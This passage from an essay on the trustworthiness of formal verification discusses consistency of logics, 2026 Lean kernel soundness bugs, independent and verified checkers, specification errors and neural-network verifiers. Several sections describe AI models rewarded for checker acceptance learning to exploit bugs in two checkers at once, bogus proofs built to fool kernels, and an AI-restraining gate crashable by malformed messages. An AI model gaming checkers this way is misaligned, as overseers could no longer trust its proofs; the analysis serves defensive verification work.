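|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's logic | 1893 | Russell, 1902 | Every condition defines a set |
| Church's first logic | 1932, revised 1933 | Kleene and Rosser, 1935 | Functions can apply to themselves without restriction |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | Too many collections count as sets |
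| ZFC with Reinhardt's axiom | 1967 | Kunen, 1971 | The universe of sets has a copy of a certain kind inside itself |
| Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | Girard, by 1972 | There is a type of all types |

Frege's logic went nine years before anyone found a contradiction in it, longer than the other logics that proved inconsistent, but it had few readers. The contradiction can be stated in one line: if R is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, then R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Bertrand Russell reported this in a letter while the second volume of Frege's work was at the printer.

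By comparison, Peano published his axioms for arithmetic in 1889, and ZFC took roughly its present form in the 1920s. Both have been used far more than any theory in the table, and nobody has found a contradiction in either. Sozeau reports a similar record for Coq. As of 2021, nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules it implements in 30 years, although bugs in the program had allowed a proof of a falsehood at least once a year. However, when users added a new axiom called univalence, it turned out to conflict with an unstated assumption behind Coq's check on recursive definitions.

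The most serious recent challenge came in September 2011, when Edward Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, and even a small fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic, is inconsistent. Nelson was an accomplished Princeton mathematician who had doubted induction for decades, so people read the outline closely. Within days Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error, and Nelson agreed that it could not be fixed and withdrew the claim. The episode is some evidence that experts would take a contradiction seriously if someone found one, but it is weaker evidence about whether one exists.

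The record is biased, because a table of known contradictions can only contain those that were easy enough to find. A century of use does support the claim that ZFC has no short contradiction that resembles ordinary mathematics. That is close to the bounded assumption behind a four-year guarantee for the pump. But the bound there was about 10 trillion symbols, far longer than any proof a person has written, so applying the record to the pump requires extrapolating a long way.

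The axiom that inaccessible cardinals exist has been tested less directly than ZFC, but set theorists have spent decades studying much stronger axioms that imply there are many inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction from inaccessible cardinals would make all of those axioms inconsistent too. Reinhardt's axiom, which was found to be inconsistent with ZFC, was among the strongest proposed. This record is a fairly good reason to accept the set theory behind Lean, though it is weaker than the reasons for accepting arithmetic.

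A contradiction in ZFC would make every statement provable, but it would probably do less damage to verified software than that implies. After Russell found a contradiction in Frege's axioms, mathematicians replaced the faulty axiom and kept their theorems about numbers. Logicians later found that most of Frege's derivation of arithmetic works from a weaker principle, which is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. Engineers could likewise redo most correctness proofs in a weaker theory.

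### Artemov's argument

Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, if consistency is stated in the right form. Con(T) is a single sentence about all numbers, so T can prove it only if it also holds for the extra, infinite numbers in unintended models of arithmetic, which do not code any real proof. Artemov therefore replaces Con(T) with a series of claims, one for each formal proof D, stating that D does not end in 0 = 1. One proves the series by giving an algorithm that takes any D and produces a proof in Peano arithmetic of the claim about D, and by proving in Peano arithmetic that the algorithm always works. Artemov's algorithm uses partial definitions of truth, much like the short proofs of bounded consistency.

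This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, which is about the single sentence stating consistency. But an algorithm meeting the same description exists for every theory with enough arithmetic, including inconsistent ones. Given a derivation D, the algorithm checks whether D ends in 0 = 1. If it does not, the algorithm writes out the check as a formal proof. If it does, then D is a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, including the claim that D does not end in 0 = 1.

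Artemov's algorithm does not use this trick. Its proof relies on the truth of the axioms that appear in D, and for someone who accepts those axioms, this explains why D does not derive a contradiction. But the proof is in Peano arithmetic, and anyone who doubts Peano arithmetic has no more reason to believe this proof than any other proof in it. Artemov makes a reasonable case about what Hilbert was asking for, but the algorithm gives a developer no independent evidence that the logic is consistent.

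### How weak a theory the insulin gate needs

Primitive recursive arithmetic, Peano arithmetic, higher-order logic with infinity, ZFC and Lean's logic are listed here from weakest to strongest, and each after the first proves the previous one consistent. The insulin gate's safety proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic.

With a little care, the formal part can need even less. A real gate has a finite memory. If it works in one-minute ticks and doses come in steps of 0.05 units, its record of the last four hours has 240 entries, each between 0 and 200 steps. A state of this memory is reachable if it belongs to every set of states that contains the starting state and is closed under one more tick. The safety claim is that the total is at most L in every reachable state. This holds because the set of states with a total of at most L contains the starting state and is closed under one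 more tick.

Higher-order logic can express and prove this claim without an axiom of infinity, since the definition does not refer to the number of ticks. The gate's finite set of states then provides a model. This puts the theory on the side of the boundary described by Benzmüller and Kirchner where Gödel's theorem does not apply, because a theory with a finite model of this kind cannot express arithmetic. Everything the theory proves about the gate is also true in this model, which is a stronger guarantee than consistency.

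Concluding that the pump never exceeds the limit still requires some induction outside the formal proof, to show that a run of any length passes only through reachable states. For a four-year run, this means applying "if this state is reachable, so is the next" about 2.1 million times.

A developer can still write the proof in Lean, which has better tools. Lean will list the axioms a proof uses, but this list does not show how strong a theory the proof needs, because much of Lean's strength comes from its rules and universes. This hardly matters for the gate, because the theorem also has a proof in a far weaker theory. The developer can rely on that proof for the theorem's truth and use Lean to check that nobody skipped a case.

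## How reliable are the programs that check proofs?

Lean's kernel could accept a proof that a faulty gate keeps to its limit, either because the logic is inconsistent or because the kernel has a soundness bug, an error in its own code. The patient would get the same overdose in both cases. The proof may follow every rule if the logic is inconsistent, but otherwise it must break a rule, which the kernel misses because of the bug.

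A soundness bug is a programming error, so the developers can correct the program and recheck the old proofs, and every proof that did not depend on the bug will still pass. A contradiction in the logic would instead force mathematicians to change the axioms or rules and then work out which theorems can still be proved. Soundness bugs are also far more common than contradictions in established theories. A single release of Lean in August 2026 listed fixes for five soundness bugs.

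Lean's logic is slightly harder to separate from the kernel, the program that checks its proofs, because nobody has written out all of the logic's rules in mathematical form. The missing rules concern inductive definitions, which introduce a new type by listing the ways to build its members. Carneiro concedes that the formal account of Lean's theory has "not yet pinned down" what a valid inductive definition may add to it. For the more complicated kinds, the kernel's code is the closest thing to a complete statement of the rules.

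### Kernels and independent checkers

Most of the code in a proof assistant such as Lean is outside the kernel and helps users build proofs. This code also runs metaprograms, which users write to build proofs automatically. Because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it, the trusted part can be small enough for a few people to read in full. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines of code.

In the family of systems that includes HOL Light and Isabelle, the programming language protects the kernel. "Theorem" is a data type, and only the kernel's functions, one for each rule of the logic, can create a value of that type. A metaprogram can call these functions in any order but can't create a theorem without them. Lean and Rocq also keep the finished proof as an object that can be saved to a file. Another kernel, written by different programmers in a different language, can then check the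 proof again.

Lean's kernel does much more than HOL Light's. In the pure logic, the number 1,000 is zero with "add one" applied a thousand times. Calculating with numbers in this form is very slow, so the kernel stores them in the ordinary way and has fast built-in versions of 15 functions such as addition and division. A bug in this arithmetic code could make a false statement provable. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added the fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and a direct way of reading a field of a record, and some soundness bugs came with these additions.

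When the author of a proof may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator. The user writes a file that states the theorem, and the author supplies another with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles the author's file in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It then confirms that the theorem matches the user's and passes the data to a kernel. According to Comparator's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the user has to assume that the sandbox works, that the kernel is correct, and that the user has not compiled the author's file before.

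### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean and Lean's independent checkers. False is a standard contradictory statement in these systems, like 0 = 1 in arithmetic. That month, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, claimed that some independent kernel had caught every soundness bug in Lean 4 so far.

Patrick Hulin found a new bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to check one kind of declaration for stray variables. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on July 22, the bug let a malicious metaprogram get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The practical danger was small because such a metaprogram could already do this in cruder ways, and Comparator blocks this exploit.

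The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a complete Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar, who co-wrote the verified checker Candle, knew that the proof was bogus. He published it as part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, so he had a commercial interest in showing that Lean's kernel could fail.

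*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes much of de Moura's account of what went wrong. When the kernel processed a nested inductive type, it rewrote the definition in a simpler form. This dropped any parameter that the definition never used, and the kernel did not check what the author had supplied for it. The software that translates ordinary Lean source code does make this check, so only a metaprogram that sent its definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

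De Moura calls this an implementation bug and says Lean's theory has no hole. I think he is right, because the definition supplied something of the wrong type, which no reasonable version of the rules would allow. But the bug was in the part of Lean that both Carneiro's 2019 soundness proof and the newer formal account leave out.

This bug also got past Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. The August release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, along with a possible sixth and several changes that only make the kernel check more. Two of the five bugs affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

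In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a contradiction outside Lean's kernel while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. Given an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean has an optional feature that proves a statement by running compiled code, so users of that feature could prove that the result was both empty and not empty. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

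Lean did record the use of compiled code. Any proof that uses compiled code in this way depends on an extra axiom, which Lean shows when a user asks which axioms the theorem relies on. Carneiro had already described this kind of evaluation as "unsound by design", because compiled code can differ from the definition in the logic. A developer with a proof about an insulin gate should read the list of axioms and reject the proof if this one is on it. This check takes seconds, but it does not detect a kernel bug, which adds no axiom to the list.

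### One proof, two bugs

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda makes the check that Lean's kernel left out, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug in how it handled fields of records. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version already had the fix before anyone reported the Lean bug.

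So de Moura's claim from March is still literally true, because an up-to-date nanoda rejects the proof. But it offered less protection than it seemed to, because it said only that each bug in Lean's kernel had been visible to some other checker. A user needs at least one of the versions installed on their computer to reject any given false proof, and for at least a week the official kernel and the main external checker did not meet that condition. skybrian's excerpts support a narrower conclusion, that checking with an independent kernel still works but users need current versions of both kernels.

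If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and false proofs run into their bugs by accident and independently, both together should accept only one in a million. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker separately, then try to use both bugs in a single proof. The work for the two searches adds up instead of multiplying. Not every pair of bugs can be combined, since each checker still has to accept the part of the proof that is aimed at the other. The bugs in Lean's kernel and the old nanoda did combine, because Lean's kernel never examined one part of the proof, and that part could contain anything, including something that the old nanoda mishandled.

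An AI model could do this without intending to. If developers reward a model in training whenever a checker accepts its proof, they reward it for finding a bug as much as for finding a real proof. If the training uses two checkers, they reward it for exploiting bugs in both. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. If he is right, more bugs will turn up close together.

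### More checkers

Lean's developers responded to the July bugs by promising to invest in more independent kernels and more testing. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for such kernels. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The suite tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs, which the entry should reject, and 150 valid ones.

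Lean's official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one of them, and the worst accepted six. These nine entries accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, at least 16 of them on tests of nested inductive types, the feature behind the Collatz bug. Six entries, from what appear to be four separate projects, accepted the same invalid proof. Programmers who work independently tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so even without an attacker, the chance that two kernels fail together is higher than the product of their individual chances of failing.

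There are also fewer independent checkers than entries, because some entries are variants of one another. Lean4Lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean, follows the official C++ kernel so closely that it probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation", according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It did share the Collatz bug, because it had copied the kernel's faulty treatment of nested types.

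A perfect score on the suite is weak evidence that a kernel is free of bugs nobody has thought of, because nobody has written tests for them. The suite does make known mistakes hard to repeat, and it gives developers of new kernels a list of the mistakes others have made.

### Verified checkers

One can also prove that the checker is correct. Gödel's theorem does not rule out most of this, because the claim that a program accepts only proofs that follow the rules does not imply that the rules are consistent.

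Candle has a correctness proof that covers its machine code. A missing check like the one in Lean's kernel would have made that proof fail. Users of Candle still rely on its logic, the hardware, and HOL4, the unverified proof assistant that checked the correctness proof. An error in HOL4 would matter only if that proof happened to depend on it, which is much less likely than HOL4 having an error somewhere. The larger drawback for Lean users is that Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic and cannot read Lean proofs.

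Lean4Lean is meant to fill that gap. It does the same things in the same order as the official kernel, which makes it a poor independent check on the kernel but means that a proof about one program is good evidence about the other. Carneiro has verified the four central functions, which simplify expressions, work out their types and decide when two expressions are equal. The proofs still depend on some unproved conjectures about Lean's type theory, and they do not yet cover inductive types, the reading of record fields, or the step that adds a new definition to the kernel's records. The July bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda were in the first two of these areas.

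Gödel's theorem makes it hard to prove that the checker always finishes, just as it forced the MetaCoq project to assume normalization. Lean's simplification procedure also loops forever on at least one known example. Lean4Lean therefore counts nested calls and stops after 1,000, which has been enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Stopping is safe because the checker then rejects the proof.

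The unfinished verification has already uncovered one soundness bug. Lean stores a number with each expression to indicate whether the expression contains loose variables, which are defined outside it. The number has only 20 bits, so a deeply nested expression could overflow it. Lean detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with the value 0, which means no loose variables. As a result, the kernel could treat two different expressions as equal. Carneiro found the bug after failing to prove a theorem about the function that computes this number, and then used the bug to derive a contradiction. A test would have caught it only if someone had tried an expression with millions of layers.

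### Smaller kernels

Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz affair. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, he asks why inductive types and recursive functions need to be in the kernel at all. He says he is not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

When a user defines a type of trees in Isabelle/HOL, software outside the kernel constructs the trees from simpler objects and proves that they behave as they should, using only the basic rules. If that software has a bug, the construction fails and the user sees an error message. The same mistake inside a kernel can produce a false theorem. A small kernel therefore greatly reduces the amount of code that can make a false statement pass, although it does not reduce the total amount of code, because some component has to do this work in any proof assistant.

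A small kernel would be slower and less convenient. People who use Lean and Rocq want to write a program and prove things about it in one language, and they want the kernel to run that program quickly during a proof. A small kernel would have to justify each step of the calculation from basic rules. Breitner has begun work on a compromise in which users keep Lean's inductive types and a separate tool translates them into simpler ones, so that a simpler kernel can check the result.

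I find Paulson's argument convincing for the insulin gate. The proof is short, needs no nested types and hardly any calculation, and can be done in higher-order logic without the axiom of infinity. A developer could write a second version for HOL Light or Candle to check, with perhaps a few days of extra work. That would help more than using a second Lean kernel, because a bug in the treatment of Lean's inductive types cannot affect a checker that doesn't have those types. This is not practical for a very large Lean proof, because translating it would be a major project.

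### Proofs that nobody reads

AI systems now write proofs far too long for a person to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, it posted a Lean proof along with the conventional one. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thought the Lean proof had received too little attention. Several other recent AI results in mathematics came with Lean proofs.

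Checking such proofs again takes little computing time. Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes when exported, and in the Lean Kernel Arena's measurements the official kernel checks it in about 34 minutes of processor time. The Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports 16 minutes for nanoda, and the fastest entry needs about one. The suite also contains a 1.5-gigabyte proof called "navier-stokes-euler", which takes the official kernel 11 minutes and nanoda 8. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept this proof and eight decline it, crash or run out of time. The remaining entry, Lean4Lean, wrongly rejects it, an error that wastes time but does not let a false theorem through.

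A developer can therefore run half a dozen kernels on a proof of almost any size, and has little excuse for using only one. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because every kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

In 2026, two practitioners bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will publish an AI-written Lean proof that is wrong, passes Comparator, and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem. Kumar's proof would not have qualified, because people who examined it soon noticed the cheat.

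The one who expects this to happen has a background in security as well as formal methods. He expects it mainly because AI companies have strong incentives to train models on Lean proofs, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice. Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look odd under some other test. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary source code.

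I lean toward the second view for famous theorems, where dozens of specialists will start checking the proof within hours. It is less reassuring for verified software. No forum will discuss a proof that an insulin gate respects its limit, and the only people likely to examine it work for the manufacturer. They would have to do the checking that outside specialists do for a famous theorem.

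## What can fail in a verified system when the logic and the checker are right?

Suppose that T is consistent and the kernel has no bugs. The theorem about the insulin gate is then true, but it is about a mathematical object, and the physical pump attached to the patient may not behave as that object does.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer used this difference to argue that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs. In *Program verification* he separated algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which have effects when they run on physical machines. In his view, people can prove theorems about an algorithm, but they can learn what a machine will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.

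The article made many computer scientists angry. A letter of protest, *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that absolute guarantees had never been the purpose of verification. The logician Jon Barwise was calmer. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he pointed out that every application of mathematics to the physical world has the same gap, since the theorems are about a model and are useful only as far as the model fits. He thought models of computers fit better than most, because people designed the computers. He was much more worried about the computer's surroundings and users, and wrote that modeling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modeling what a user believes and wants.

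Fetzer's main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that pure deduction could in principle reveal every consequence of running a program. When Barwise quoted that line, the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain that Barwise had dropped the words "in any given environment". Those words matter because a proof depends on a description of the environment and cannot show that the description is accurate.

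Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer refutes only people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Each assumption about the hardware or the compiler has to be dealt with, but not necessarily by proof. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test the parts they assumed to be correct. Testing has limits too, because a computer system, in Paulson's comparison, is like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

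Fetzer was right that no theorem can guarantee what a pump will do, but a proof reduces the possible causes of failure to a list engineers can work through. The specification may be wrong, something in the trusted base may fail, or the running system may differ from the one in the theorem.

### Proving the wrong statement

A developer usually starts from a sentence in English and translates it into a formal specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, measured how often this translation goes wrong. They audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a Lean specification written by a person. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the human-written ones.

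The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check using random testing had found only 18 problems.

Of the 80 errors, 48 were slips in writing Lean and 21 were misreadings of the English. The most common slip was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the insulin gate, a developer who means "if the clock works, the total is at most L" might write "the clock works and the total is at most L". No program can guarantee that its clock works, so the proof would fail and the developer would find the mistake.

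The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the developer means "the total is at most L and the log records the dose" but writes "if the total is at most L, the log records the dose". A gate that doesn't enforce the limit can satisfy the second statement, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof even though the patient has no protection.

The audit confirms that a successful proof is weak evidence that a specification is right. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. The Claude agent did this for 34 problems, the GPT-5.4 agent for 33 and the Kimi agent for 24. It happened more often when the error had weakened the specification. Comparing two specifications that different authors had written from the same English description exposed far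 more of the errors.

The agents also proved programs correct against specifications they had written themselves. With some written guidance, the Claude agent did this for 148 problems, and the audit judged its specification valid in 145 of them. The figures were 128 of 142 for GPT-5.4 and 95 of 119 for Kimi. Depending on the agent, the audit did not confirm the specification for 2% to 20% of these machine-checked programs.

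These percentages are rough because they include cases where an agent failed to finish the comparison, and because each agent judged its own specifications, though Sosso and colleagues also inspected Claude's work. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the problems were single short functions, and a medical device needs a much longer specification. Most errors in Claude's specifications were missing constraints, which a proof tends not to reveal because they make the specification weaker.

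For 13 more problems, the English itself allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the human specification, most often about inputs at the edge of the allowed range. Similarly, for the insulin gate, "the last four hours" may or may not include a dose delivered exactly four hours ago. Two engineers could choose different readings, prove different theorems, and both report that the gate enforces the limit.

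A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. In CLEVER, any two impossible specifications count as equivalent, and the Claude agent proved two such equivalences. Developers can show that a specification is satisfiable by producing one program that meets it. To catch a specification that is too weak, they can delete the comparison with L from the gate and try to prove the theorem again. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem does not show that the gate enforces the limit.

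### A verified program under attack

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that merely copied its input would satisfy this theorem too, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format.

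*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent tried to break a program verified in Lean. The experiment relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on a huge number of random or malformed inputs to see whether it misbehaves. The experimenter first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

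Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. In Lean's logic, n + 24 is always greater than n, but the C++ code used 64-bit integers, which cannot represent numbers of 2⁶⁴ or more, so for the largest possible n the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which was present in every version of Lean 4 up to then.

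The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file. Nobody had proved anything about this part. If a header listed the size of the data as several exabytes, the parser tried to allocate that much memory and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual size of the file.

The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the theorems than they may seem. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean also prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The experiment is better evidence about where a verified program remains open to attack.

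If a gate that has to restrain an AI model ran on this runtime and took a message length from the model without checking it, a malformed message could crash the gate or corrupt its memory. The proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes that the runtime works. A safe design would stop the pump whenever the gate fails and would use fixed-length messages.

### Where the bugs were in earlier systems

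Older studies found bugs in similar places. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and came with a machine-checked proof that its copies stay consistent in some precise sense. Protocols for this are hard to get right because messages can arrive late and computers can fail at any moment.

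They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | The system may carry out one request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Verdi's connecting code worked only if one read from the network returned a whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and when that happened, the server crashed while interpreting the first piece. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again, so that a user saw the reply to a message but not the message itself.

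All the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were close to the verified code, partly because they did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers. They did search specifically for protocol errors during the study, which took more than eight months, and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. The components with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, few enough to test thoroughly, and the researchers built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

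CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, is a similar case. It has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the program's behavior. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Yang and colleagues tested CompCert in 2011 with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization steps, even after about six years of processor time. In the same project, they reported 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM.

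One of CompCert's errors was in its model of the processor. A certain PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a number, and the model left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that was correct according to the proof but did not exist on the chip. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction, but without that check the compiled program could have been faulty even though the proof was correct.

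Paulson takes the evidence from CompCert to suggest that bugs do not turn up in verified code. All three cases here fit that, though three is a small sample. For the insulin gate, this means most testing should go into the code that reads the clock, interprets the AI model's messages and drives the motor.

### When the running program is not the proved one

Even with a correct specification and a working machine, the developer may run code that the theorem doesn't describe. The lean-zip package originally came with an option to use the ordinary C version of zlib. Anyone who chose that option would run code that the package's proofs did not cover.

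The difference can also arise during compilation, as it did with the string function that Trail of Bits used in its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's list of axioms for that proof includes an extra one, but an ordinary theorem about a program that uses the function needs no extra axiom. The kernel would accept the theorem, and it would be true, but the compiled program could still give the wrong answer. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report, but the mismatch itself took five days to fix.

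Rounding errors are a more common problem. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers and round the result of each operation to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose the insulin gate keeps its four-hour total as a 32-bit floating-point number, adding each new dose and subtracting each old one as it expires. When the total is just under 10 units, one update can be wrong by about half a millionth of a unit. Over four years, the gate makes about 2.1 million updates. If every error were that large and lowered the total, the recorded total would be one unit too low, and the gate would allow 11 units.

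The errors would normally mostly cancel, so the real drift would be much smaller, but a proof that uses exact numbers gives no bound on the drift. The gate can easily avoid the problem by counting whole steps, because the pump delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units and computers add whole numbers exactly as long as the numbers are not too large. Neural networks cannot avoid it so easily, because they normally do millions of floating-point operations to produce a single output.

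### How a verifier bounds a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

To verify a network, a developer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier must then show that the condition holds for every input in the region. Testing cannot do this, because even a small region contains too many inputs to try individually.

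For example, a tiny network might measure how much a patient's blood sugar has changed. Its inputs are two readings, a and b, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b), another computes ReLU(b − a), and the output is their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.

1. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so the network's output lies between 0 and 2. This is correct, but it is too loose to prove the specification. The method has lost the information that the two neurons cannot both output 1 at the same time.
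2. A better method uses straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So the first neuron outputs at most (a − b + 1)/2 and the second at most (b − a + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, a and b cancel and leave exactly 1, which proves the specification.
3. In larger networks the straight lines are often too loose as well. The verifier then splits the region into cases, such as a ≥ b and a < b. In each case here, one neuron outputs 0 and the other just subtracts one reading from the other, so the bound is easy to find. If a case is still too hard, the verifier splits it again.

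The last method, branch and bound, can settle any question about a ReLU network in exact arithmetic if it has enough time. But it may need to split each neuron into two cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Verifiers are useful in practice because good straight-line bounds let them rule out most of these combinations without checking each one.

### What the competitions test

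*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual contest between such verifiers. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI model, since its developers built it with Claude Code in two months.

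The smallest networks in the contest have a few hundred parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest has 138 million. A network's size is a poor guide to what a proof about it would establish, because the region of inputs the proof covers matters just as much. For the largest network, which classifies photographs, some problems let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary slightly. A problem's inclusion in the contest does not mean that any tool can solve it within the time limit.

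*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the same problems in more detail. One set concerns networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, engineers can write rules that cover a large range of situations. Other problems involve checking whether a network's estimate of the remaining life of an aircraft part stays within an expected range, or whether its predictions for a power grid respect the limits of the transmission lines.

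Image classifiers are harder to specify, because nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a truck". Developers usually verify local robustness instead, which means proving that no small change to the pixels of a particular picture changes the classifier's answer. The proof applies only to that picture and to small changes in its pixel values. It does not cover fog or a different camera angle unless somebody models those separately.

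The contest also includes two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as large language models. Their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters, and a simpler form of normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each color value in an image may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image.

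The assumption that the checker is right is also harder to justify here than for Lean. Under the contest rules, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, but a tool that reports that a property holds does not have to supply a proof that another program could check. To catch errors, the organizers include problems with known answers. In one set, every property is false but the violating inputs are hard to find, so any tool that claims to have proved one of these properties probably has a bug.

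A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool still scores above zero if fewer than one in 16 of its answers is wrong. This is reasonable for a contest but far too lenient for a medical device. Some answers also have weaker support than others. SobolBox, for example, can report that a property holds after sampling many inputs, and its developer describes such answers as unsound.

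### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

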